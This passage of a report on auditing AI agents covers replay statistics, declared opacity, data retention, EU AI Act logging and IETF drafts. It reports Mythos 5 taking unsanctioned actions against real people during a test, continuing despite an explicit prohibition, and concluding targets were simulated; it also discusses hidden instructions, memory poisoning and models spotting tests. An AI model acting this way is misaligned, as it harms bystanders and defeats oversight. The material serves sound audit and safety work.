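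| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In one case, the data contained a negative price for a trade. Claude Sonnet 4 decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool that escalates a problem to a person in only one. An auditor who compared only the decisions would miss this difference. Comparing only the tool calls can also mislead. In three cases, GPT-OSS 20B used the same tools in the same order but its decisions differed.

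The models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The three-run rows also aren't directly comparable with the eight-run rows, because more runs give more chances to differ. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that chooses one label 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs would all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs only 43% of the time.

Long runs are less likely to repeat than short ones. If an agent takes 50 steps and has a 98% chance of repeating each one, it will repeat the whole run only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). To check a disputed action, it usually makes more sense to restart the model from the context recorded just before that action than to replay the whole run.

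### When the action doesn't happen again

Suppose the firm reruns the step that produced tx-23 twenty times, and the model never chooses the press address. Whether this is good evidence that the log is false depends on how often the model would choose that address. If the probability in one run is p and the runs are independent, the chance that the model never chooses it in n reruns is (1 − p)^n.

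| Probability of the action in one run | Chance that 20 reruns all miss it | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0008 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 299 |

Twenty reruns without the action are therefore strong evidence against a probability of 0.3, but perfectly ordinary if the probability is 0.05.

Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that someone invented the log entry, and that the model would never choose the press address if so. If the model would choose that address in 30% of replays when the entry is genuine, the 20 failures raise the chance that it was invented to 99%, but if the rate would be 5%, they raise it only to 24%. The auditor usually doesn't know which rate is right, so a failure to reproduce an action is rarely enough to call a log false.

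Some tests have enough original runs to estimate how often an action occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, or about 21%. At that rate, five reruns would miss such actions 31% of the time, but 20 would miss them less than 1% of the time. The 21% rate covers unsanctioned actions of any kind, and a particular action could be rarer. If it occurred in 1 of 43 runs, 20 reruns would miss it 62% of the time.

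### Changing one input

To find out whether a hidden instruction caused tx-23, the firm could run the step 20 times with the original document and 20 times with neutral text in place of the instruction. If the model chose the press address in 12 of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, the instruction almost certainly affected the choice. But if it chose that address in only two of the first 20 and none of the second, the result would be very weak evidence, because two such runs out of 40 would both fall in the first group about a quarter of the time even if the instruction had no effect.

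A replay that shows no change can also mislead. The hidden instruction and the lawyer's ambiguous request might each have been enough to make the model choose the press, just as a low income and a postcode might each be enough for the lender to refuse a loan. The firm would have to test the instruction and the request separately and together.

Replaying a run takes extra care when the agent has a long-term memory. In Ren and colleagues' fictional Nvidia trade, the agent reads the false headline on the first day and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It relies on this belief when it buys shares on the third and fifth days. If a reviewer removes the headline but leaves the belief in memory, the agent may well buy the shares anyway. To remove both, the reviewer would need a record that links the belief to the headline.

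#### The AISI reruns

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used altered reruns to investigate one of its own incidents. In July 2026, during the cybersecurity test with the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people as simulated, so one possible explanation was that it believed this and would have stopped if it had known they were real.

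*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested this. They took the condensed history that the model would work from shortly before a key action, and made up to 16 edits indicating in various ways that the main target was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model invented the tool responses, so nothing reached the internet. They did 25 runs of Mythos 5 with no edits, 25 with two, and so on up to 16.

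The edits didn't change how often Mythos 5 continued. With all 16 in place, it continued in all 25 runs. Yet with only about four edits, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered more than half the time that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. A lack of information therefore can't fully explain the behavior in these reruns.

The researchers then kept the 16 edits and added a section that explicitly told the model not to act against these people. The model still acted against them in 3 of 25 runs. The drop from 25 to 3 is far too large to be chance, so the prohibition had a strong effect. The size of the effect is less certain, since 3 of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. If the true rate was 12%, ten runs would have had a 28% chance of showing no violations.

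#### What the reruns left unexplained

None of the reruns reproduced the original conditions exactly. The model's own condensed history contained words such as "persona" that wrongly implied the people were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these even in the runs with no other edits. The results therefore can't show how much the original wording contributed to the incident.

The reruns also began after the model had settled on its plan, so they test whether it would continue, not why it started. GPT-5.5 often continued in the same reruns. But in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios that began earlier, it never got as far as delivering malicious code to an outsider, mostly because of practical obstacles, according to its reasoning text. Mythos 5 delivered such code in 60% of runs.

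The researchers also asked the model about the target after every turn to see how its answers changed. The further it got into a run, the more often it said that the target was simulated. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from these 25 runs and judged that they pointed against this conclusion in 18 and supported it in one. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish its task. That would fit the results, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they don't have details of the training.

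Replays are also less reliable when a model detects that they are replays. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued in these reruns, but its reasoning text mentioned more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it keeps to the limits people set for it, so it might have behaved differently in a real task. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the reruns because its reasoning text so often raised the possibility of a simulation. In 89% of its runs across the 100 scenarios, that text described the tool results as fabricated. An investigator who has the real tool responses should therefore use them wherever they fit and invent only those that are missing.

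## Disclosing what cannot be examined

The training details that Järviniemi and colleagues lacked presumably exist at Anthropic. An auditor of the document agent would face similar gaps, such as deleted logs and reasoning text that only the provider can read. A firm that knows about these gaps can describe them before anyone complains.

"Declared opacity" is an explicit statement of which part of an agent's operation an examiner can't inspect, which examiners this applies to, and why. The term is convenient but not established.

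### Four causes of opacity

People often call an AI system a "black box" without saying what prevents them from seeing inside. There are at least four possible causes, each with a different remedy.

| Cause | Example at the document firm | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can yet interpret it | The computation that led the model to the press address | Better interpretability methods, or altered reruns in the meantime |
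| The owner withholds it | The full reasoning text, which the provider doesn't release | The provider's consent, a contract or a court order |
| Nobody recorded it, or someone deleted it | The grant log for the hour when the agent sent tx-31 | Only a copy that another party kept |
| It exists, but this examiner may not see it | Clients' confidential papers in the prompt | A different examiner, or a redacted copy |

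Someone who is refused information may not be able to tell whether it is withheld or restricted. If it is restricted, some outsiders may already qualify to see it. For example, a court-appointed expert might be allowed to read client papers that a firm must keep from a journalist.

One component can be opaque for several reasons, and the reasons can change over time. Suppose the provider withholds the full reasoning text behind tx-23 and deletes it after 30 days. A court order could get the auditor the text on day 20 but not on day 40. Even if the auditor got it in time, the text might not explain the model's choice. If the firm cited only "technical complexity", the auditor wouldn't know there was a deadline for obtaining the text.

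In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, most people's lack of technical training, and the difficulty of interpreting the algorithms. Cofone draws a similar distinction in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, an essay published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI in June 2026. Cofone argues that technical complexity still permits partial disclosure, such as error rates and test methods, and that experts can make up for other people's lack of training. Where the cause is secrecy, someone has to ask whether the reason for it is sound.

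The table leaves out lack of training because an untrained auditor still has the evidence and only needs help reading it. It adds missing records and restricted access, which matter more for agents. A dispute about an agent often concerns a single event, and the only record of it may be gone.

### The UnitedHealth case

Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care such as rehabilitation, and to recommend how long to cover it. The case shows how opacity can be a choice, although the tool isn't an agent.

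UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about the tool. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to give specific parties, under set conditions, policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on how its internal AI review board works. The court didn't require the company to publish source code, and complying with the order required no advance in interpretability.

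Some of the most useful information was simple performance data. According to Cofone, a Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the tool went live. According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one in 500 patients appealed. The reversal rate doesn't give the overall error rate, because patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. But these figures were still a good reason to investigate, and UnitedHealth could have released them without revealing how the tool worked.

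Cofone concludes that the company resisted disclosure because it would have shown what the system was doing. That is plausible, but the court order alone doesn't establish the motive. Companies also resist disclosure in lawsuits because it is expensive.

### What a declaration should contain

A useful declaration has six parts:

- **The component.** "The full reasoning text" is better than "the model", because the reader can tell what remains open to inspection.
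- **The cause.** If several causes apply, the declaration should list them all.
- **Who could lift the restriction.** This might be the provider, the firm, a client or a court, and in some cases nobody.
- **The substitute evidence.** An auditor needs to know what else could answer at least part of the question.
- **The claims that the firm can no longer make.** A firm that can't examine something shouldn't advertise as if it could.
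- **A date for review.** Providers change their terms, and researchers may learn to interpret what they can't interpret today.

The claims the firm has to abandon are probably the most important part of the disclosure, because opacity then puts the firm at a disadvantage. If the firm admits that no outsider can check its approvals, it has to stop telling clients that a person approves every email.

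Zhao's worksheet for the March emails is a good model because it puts gaps the firm can fix in one row and matters that cannot be examined in another. The fixable gaps include the missing outside checkpoint for the agent's log and the gateway's failure to record which program sent each email. What Alvarez understood or intended cannot be examined. Keeping the two apart makes it harder for a firm to present a missing setting as a limit of the technology.

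### How long providers keep their copies

To write an entry about deleted records, the firm needs its provider's current terms. Under OpenAI's terms as of November 2026, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API (the interface through which a harness sends requests) for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy, services where the customer controls retention, and separate agreements.

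Both of these periods are maximums. Anthropic also sets a minimum for its "Covered Models", a list it started in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It keeps prompts and replies from these models for at least 30 days by default, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires otherwise. An auditor who asks for a record on day 20 can expect it to exist if the minimum applies, but not necessarily if there is only a maximum.

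The retention period also depends on which features the harness uses. OpenAI's Responses API stores response data for at least 30 days by default, while its Conversations feature keeps data until someone deletes it. How a firm accesses the model can matter too. Anthropic's *API and data retention* directs firms that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock to Amazon's retention terms, although the rule for Covered Models applies there as well.

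Even zero-retention agreements have exceptions. Some OpenAI features still store data, and according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic generally requires limited retention for Covered Models, even for customers with such agreements. Anthropic doesn't apply retention changes retroactively, so a firm that turns retention on after an incident can't recover earlier calls that way.

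Zero retention protects confidential data, but it makes some misuse harder to detect. OpenAI says that serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, including when an agent continues after being told to stop. Its answer is Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems review related interactions without showing their contents to OpenAI's staff. The customer either stores the data itself or holds the encryption keys to data that OpenAI stores. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any alert, unless the customer chooses to share more.

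This arrangement could preserve evidence that ordinary zero retention would destroy, but an auditor could no longer treat the stored data as a copy outside the customer's control. The auditor would need to know whether the customer could have altered or deleted it, and whether they would hand over the keys.

### A declaration for the document agent

Suppose the document firm's provider returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, sometimes updates the model without notice, and deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. The firm might publish the following declaration.

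| | Reasoning | Model version | Provider's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What an auditor can't examine** | The full reasoning text, since our log contains only a summary | Whether the provider changed the model between two dates | The provider's copy of any call more than 30 days old |
| **Cause** | The provider withholds the text, and nobody can fully interpret the computation behind it | The provider doesn't announce every update | The provider deletes its copies under its standard terms |
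| **Who could lift the restriction** | The provider could release any text it still has, but nobody can yet make the computation fully interpretable | The provider, by reporting an exact version with every reply | Nobody after deletion, but we could agree on a longer period beforehand |
| **Substitute evidence** | Full prompts, tool calls and altered reruns | Weekly results from a fixed set of test prompts | Our agent log, with a nightly checkpoint held by outside counsel, and the gateway and grant logs |
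| **Claims we no longer make** | "Our logs show why the agent chose a recipient" | "The model we tested is the model that sent this email" | "The provider can confirm what the model wrote at any time" |
| **Next review** | June 1, 2027, or when a new model arrives | June 1, 2027, or when the provider offers fixed versions | June 1, 2027, or when the terms change |

The gaps affect one another. Altered reruns are supposed to make up for the hidden reasoning, so the firm should run them soon after an incident, before the provider changes the model.

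The weekly tests are only a partial substitute for an exact version number. Suppose an update changes the answers to 5% of prompts like those in the test set. A set of 30 prompts would miss the update about 21% of the time (0.95^30), even if the model's answers never varied at random. In practice they do vary, so the firm would also get false alarms. If the provider offered a fixed version, using it would be much better.

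The substitutes for the provider's copies, even a checkpointed log, may not match what the model wrote. The firm could fix this by having outside counsel collect the provider's copies each week, before the provider deletes them. Counsel would then hold a lot of confidential material, so the firm might do this only for emails.

An auditor should check the declaration before accepting it. The auditor should be able to confirm the deletion period in the provider's published terms, but may have to ask the provider to confirm what reasoning text it holds and when it changed the model.

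### What existing forms ask for

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short form to accompany an agent. Five of its questions cover the actions the agent records, the phases of a run, the policies a machine can check, the chain of responsibility and how the record is protected. The sixth is what happens when logs are missing or detached from the run. In their example card for Aegis, the answer is that it has no built-in recovery and depends on external evidence.

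That is an honest answer, but an auditor would also want to know what the external evidence is, who holds it and for how long. The card has no field for the cause of a gap or the claims that the gap rules out. Nian and colleagues suggest having agent frameworks generate part of the card from their own settings, which should help keep it accurate, but a person would still have to explain why something is missing.

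*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, provides much more detailed templates, but only for datasets and models. It leaves whole AI systems to future work because documentation practices for them are less mature. Its definition of a model excludes even the filters that check the model's output. The document agent's harness, approval settings and logs are therefore all outside the draft's scope.

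The draft tells organizations to leave private and proprietary information out of public documents, but its templates don't require them to list what they left out. A document can also omit every "recommended" field and still conform. A model's change log is optional, so a provider could conform without listing the updates that matter to the document firm.

NIST's draft comes closest to declared opacity in its advice on training data. It says that if a developer can't make a dataset public, the documentation should still describe the characteristics readers need to know, as far as the developer's objectives allow. The templates also permit extra fields, so an industry group could add a declaration of opacity without waiting for a new standard. Use of the draft is voluntary. NIST took comments until September 16, 2026, and says the next revision may be final.

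*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The share of missing entries was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Only Claude Code had information of all eight kinds.

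The records available to users varied just as widely. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning, while six showed summarized reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they reached a limit. Many of these products have since changed, so the figures are better evidence of a general pattern than of what any one agent offers now.

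The index sensibly separates "None found", meaning no public information, from "None", meaning confirmed absence. A developer that has published no safety tests may have run some privately or none at all. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. A declaration would settle many of the "None found" cases, because the developer would have to say whether the information exists.

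For some agents, no single company could write the whole declaration. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses configure their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the businesses can't inspect the underlying model, so each would have to declare its own part.

### When secrecy should give way

Declaring opacity could make it easier for a firm to withhold information. The firm might list everything embarrassing as "opaque", publish the list and call itself transparent. It would also be tempted to blame technical limits, since nobody expects a firm to disclose what no one can interpret. Requiring the firm to state the cause of each gap helps somewhat, because an auditor can ask whether anyone at the firm or the provider can read the missing material. But this won't accomplish much unless clients or regulators penalize false answers and refuse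 to accept the claims the firm has abandoned.

Security and privacy are often good reasons to keep logs secret, and they can also be reasons to withhold parts of the declaration. If it listed a mail server whose emails the gateway doesn't record, an employee would know how to leak a document unnoticed. The firm could publish a general version and give auditors a detailed one. Amironesei and Dunietz similarly expect public documents to be less comprehensive than those for regulators or business partners.

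Another objection is that people who know how a system works will game it. Cofone replies that this is a problem only if people can easily change what the system measures without improving their actual standing. Borrowers who build up a better payment history to get a better score from a credit model aren't gaming it, because they have become better credit risks.

The same test gives different results for different parts of the document agent. It is reasonable for the firm to keep the exact rules of a filter for hidden instructions secret, because an attacker who knew them could easily reword an instruction to get past the filter without making it less harmful. The firm can publish P-7, because the only way to satisfy it is to get a person to approve the recipient and the attachment, which is what the firm wants. Publishing the provider's deletion period mostly helps people with a complaint,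 who would otherwise not know how quickly they need to act.

Cofone accepts that trade secrets can deserve protection, particularly in competitive markets for consumer products. The argument is weaker when a system makes regulated decisions or when public money pays for it, and it rarely justifies hiding error rates. The people who choose secrecy often benefit from it, so they shouldn't be the only judges of whether it is necessary. Cofone suggests asking what a specific disclosure would compromise. A provider may have good reason not to publish all its models' reasoning text, but showing an investigator the text behind one email, under a confidentiality agreement, would reveal far less.

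Disclosure can therefore proceed in stages. Cofone would start with overall outcomes, which carry little risk when disclosed and indicate whether anyone needs to look further. For example, the document firm could publish the share of its agent's external emails that had no matching grant. If that share were high, it would be fair to expect the firm to open more records to an auditor or explain what harm this would do.

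This approach suits nH Predict better than the document agent. An insurer makes thousands of similar decisions, so a sudden rise in denials is easy to notice. The document agent sends few emails, and one can do serious damage while barely changing the overall figures. After an email like tx-23, an auditor should be able to request the records of that run even if the firm's published figures look excellent.

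## What laws and standards require to be logged

An auditor can only request records that someone kept, and so far the law requires very few organizations to keep records for AI agents. The most important logging rules, in the European Union's AI Act, cover only "high-risk" systems and do not apply before December 2027. Technical standards and drafts are more detailed, but most are unfinished and none is binding by itself.

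### When the EU AI Act applies to an agent

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) gives separate duties to the supplier of an AI system, which it calls the "provider", and to the organization that uses the system, which it calls the "deployer". A company such as OpenAI isn't necessarily the supplier of an agent that someone else builds on its model. The Act also covers suppliers outside the EU that sell there (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the document firm built its agent itself, it is both supplier and deployer.

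Whether an agent is high-risk under Article 6 of the EU AI Act depends on its product type or intended use, not just on whether it acts by itself. It is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Systems with a listed use are exempt if they pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

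Annex III's list of high-risk uses doesn't include summarizing a client's folder and emailing the result. It covers the administration of justice, but only for AI that helps a court, or a body that settles disputes outside court, research and apply the law. The document agent works for a law firm's client, so it is probably not high-risk. It would be high-risk if the firm used it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a firm that puts someone else's general-purpose product to a high-risk use also takes on the supplier's duties.

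#### The dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, moved the start of the logging duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The EU delayed them mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. Many pages still say that the duties began in August 2026.

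A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply needs to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, its supplier and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A supplier might replace an agent's model, add tools or rewrite the harness several times a year, and the amendment doesn't settle which of these changes would be significant.

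The amendment also mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of technologies that assessment bodies use to describe what they are qualified to assess, so the mention doesn't make agents high-risk.

#### Powers over models are separate

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the general-purpose models that agents run on, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). An evaluation could reveal that a model tends to follow hidden instructions, but these powers don't require the document firm to log its agent's emails.

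The amendment also makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising systems whose supplier belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The AI Office would normally supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, for example. If a separate company uses that agent, its national authority would still supervise that company.

### What a high-risk system has to log

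Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The supplier must build in this capability. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

Article 12 requires logging events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the supplier monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, it does not list the fields to log. An email to the wrong recipient could easily be relevant to a risk, so a supplier would have good reason to log the address. But another supplier could log only the time and the tool's name and argue that this was enough.

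The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. With a similar list for agents, an auditor would know what to expect in every log.

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) also don't require a hash chain, a second writer or a record of each approval. Zhao makes the broader point that Article 12 doesn't identify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. Article 14 requires human oversight, including that the people overseeing the system can stay aware of automation bias, but a log of Alvarez's clicks would be poor evidence of that awareness.

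The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which could make the logging duty more precise. It must also publish guidance on how to monitor systems after sale, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027. If it publishes the guidance on that date, suppliers of Annex III systems will have only three months before their logging duties begin.

#### How long to keep the logs

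Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If these rules applied to the document firm, in early September it could in principle delete the log of the March 6 email to the press, and the log would then be unavailable to anyone who discovered the leak in October.

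Each organization's duty covers only logs under its control, so whichever of the supplier and deployer hosts the agent's log has to keep it. But the model provider's copy of each call may be outside both organizations' control, and these articles don't seem to require anyone to keep it for six months, even though it may be the best check on the harness's log.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision it made about them using the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

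Article 86 wouldn't help someone whose confidential information the document agent sent to the press, because the agent isn't high-risk and sending the email probably doesn't count as a decision about that person. Even if it applied, Article 86 would give them a right to an explanation, not to the log.

Article 86 is more relevant to the lender that refused two low earners in postcode A. The lender could keep every log that Article 12 requires and still be unable to say whether income or postcode mattered. Article 86 doesn't specify how a deployer should check that its explanation is true.

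It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system in Article 6, which doesn't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A person who asked for an explanation today might well be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

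### The two unpublished standards

Two standards are supposed to provide some of the detail missing from Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, had reached the final-draft stage by August 28, 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18229-1, whose first part covers logging and which was still "Under Approval" on September 29. Neither had been published by then, and Zhao, who reports both dates, couldn't read either text, so it is too early to say whether they will require logs to record tool arguments or approvals, or to be protected against tampering.

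The European standard could have more legal effect in the EU than the international one. If the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal as a harmonized standard for the AI Act, authorities presume that a system following it meets the requirements it covers. The international standard wouldn't create that presumption unless Europe adopted and listed it too. A supplier may still comply without following a listed standard.

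Some products and drafts are already advertised as matching these standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, includes a mapping to both. A firm should treat such mappings as provisional until it can check them against the published texts. Sharif also writes that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognized standards, but that requirement was in the Commission's 2021 proposal and isn't in the final Act.

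### Internet drafts on agent records

Several proposals for agent logs are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can post with the IETF for discussion. A draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. A working group that adopts a draft agrees to develop it but may still change any part. Drafts often use "MUST" to mark what developers have to do to follow the draft. This creates no legal duty, although a client could create one by putting the requirement in a contract.

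#### The AI Identity Management System draft

*AI Identity Management System* (AIMS) has the strongest standing of the drafts. An IETF working group published it in September 2026 to replace the July draft by Kasselman and colleagues. It requires tamper-evident records that can be used to reconstruct an agent's behavior and permissions, but each organization decides how long to keep them.

The July draft lists seven minimum items. According to Zhao, AIMS also has seven and has the same gap. The table shows what the items might contain for one of the document agent's emails.

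| Minimum item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Authenticated identity of the agent | Document agent |
| User or system it acted for | Alvarez |
| Resource or tool | Mail service |
| Action requested and authorization decision | Send email, allowed |
| Time and correlation identifier | March 4, 10:02:14, tx-19 |
| Risk state that influenced the decision | Normal |
| Any revocation or remedy, and its cause | None |

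The list omits the action's arguments, so the entry would look the same whether the email went to the outside lawyer or to opposing counsel. Zhao proposes adding the arguments and notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, already recommends logging them.

The correlation identifier makes this gap less serious if the mail gateway also records it, because an auditor can then find the recipient in the gateway's log. If the gateway doesn't record it, or its log is gone, an agent log with every minimum item still won't show where the email went.

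AIMS leaves policy and compliance criteria to each organization, which is sensible because an IETF working group can't know whom a law firm's agent may email. Anyone judging the email therefore needs a rule like P-7 as well as the AIMS log. The drafts also leave the record's format open. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), a separate proposal posted with the IETF in July, would add a signed record of each authorization decision.

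#### Linking a request to its result

Ordinary logs may show that a payment or an email went out without connecting it to what the user wanted. The September 2026 version of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

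Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose records that would let an auditor link the user's intent, the delegation of the task, the permissions in force and the action itself. In addition to records of delegations and permission changes, they propose an interaction record, which contains the user's request and any approvals or refusals, and an action record, which shows what the agent did to an outside system.

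All records from one task would share a trace identifier, and each would point to the event before it. An auditor could start from the document agent's email and follow these links back to the lawyer's request, even if different companies kept the records.

The draft is less clear about who writes the action record. One passage says the agent does, while others describe a record produced at the boundary where the action takes effect, such as the mail service. The difference matters for an audit because only the mail service's record would be written by someone other than the agent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want the store for these records to be separate from the agent, but they also allow a simpler arrangement in which each agent runs its own store, which they acknowledge requires more trust in the agent's operator.

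Their sample action record has the same gap as AIMS. It shows that an agent created a calendar event, but not the event's title, time or guests. The field names are placeholders, so a later version could easily add these details.

The links also create privacy risks. A shared identifier lets the companies involved connect a user's activity across services and can reveal roughly how large a task was. The list of delegations sent with it can reveal who took part. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier or using a different one for each service where possible. They would replace the list with an opaque code when a task passes from one organization to another.

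This draft has weaker standing than AIMS because no working group has adopted it. On July 6, 2026, the IETF declined Kuehlewind's request for a session on forming a group to standardize agent auditing. The draft will expire on March 11, 2027 unless someone renews it.

#### Recording a decision before the action

Sharif's draft, which no working group has adopted either, would require each log entry to state whether it was written before, during or after the action. An entry written after an email went out may record that a policy check allowed it, but can't prove that the check came first. For high-risk systems, any action that changes something outside the agent, including sending a message, would need an entry beforehand.

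A dishonest harness could label a late entry as an early one. To detect this, an auditor would need both the gateway's delivery time and an outside timestamp on the entry. Sharif recommends outside timestamps only for agents with strongly verified identities.

Sharif would also keep raw personal data out of the log and store hashes of inputs and outputs instead. This protects the client, but the firm would have to keep the original contents somewhere else for an auditor to read.

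### Deadlines for reporting incidents

According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These deadlines depend on the developer being able to discover an incident and work out what happened, but they don't require a log of an agent's actions. The details that California's SB 53 requires in a report could fit in one paragraph: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

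In California, one kind of critical incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behavior. To describe such an incident accurately, the developer would need to know which model was running, whether the run was such a test, and what the model did. A record outside the model's control would be especially valuable.

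Short retention periods could also be a problem. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. Suppose a developer deletes ordinary inputs and outputs after 30 days and discovers an incident on day 25. The report is due on day 40, ten days after the deletion, so the developer has to preserve the evidence as soon as it suspects an incident. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would be due on day 28, but the investigation may take much longer.

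Neither deadline would apply to the document firm, which doesn't develop frontier models. One leaked settlement draft also falls far short of a critical safety incident.

### Testing the rules on a disputed email

Suppose the email to the press is disputed and the firm kept exactly the records that one of these texts requires. In the table, the agent counts as high-risk so that the AI Act's logging rules apply.

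| Text | What happened? | Did it comply with P-7? | Who or what was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Possibly, if the supplier chose to log the recipient and attachment | Only if the log also includes the grant | Not reliably, since no chain of delegation is required |
| AIMS minimum items | An email went out, but not to whom | No, because the recipient and attachment are missing | The agent and the user it acted for, but not the cause |
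| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Yes, if the action record includes the arguments | Yes, if the permission also names the recipient and attachment | The chain of delegation, but not necessarily a hidden instruction |
| California and New York reporting laws | No log of the email required | No | No |

None of these texts guarantees an answer to all three questions. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft comes closest, but it is also the furthest from being an accepted standard.

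The last column is the hardest to fill, even with better fields. A record of the lawyer's request wouldn't contain an instruction hidden in a document. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend storing tool outputs as hashes where possible, so someone would also have to keep the document's original text.

The firm can close most of these gaps without waiting for a new law. It could add the recipient, the attachment's hash and the grant's identifier to each AIMS entry, have the gateway record the same correlation identifier, and keep the full prompts for as long as a client might plausibly complain. A client could make all of this binding well before December 2027 by requiring it in its contract with the firm.

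## What an independent auditor needs

Suppose the client's contract does require these records, and a year later the client hires an outside auditor to examine the document agent's work. In that year the agent completed 10,000 runs and sent 400 external emails with attachments. The table covers the audit from start to finish.

| Step | Access the auditor needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
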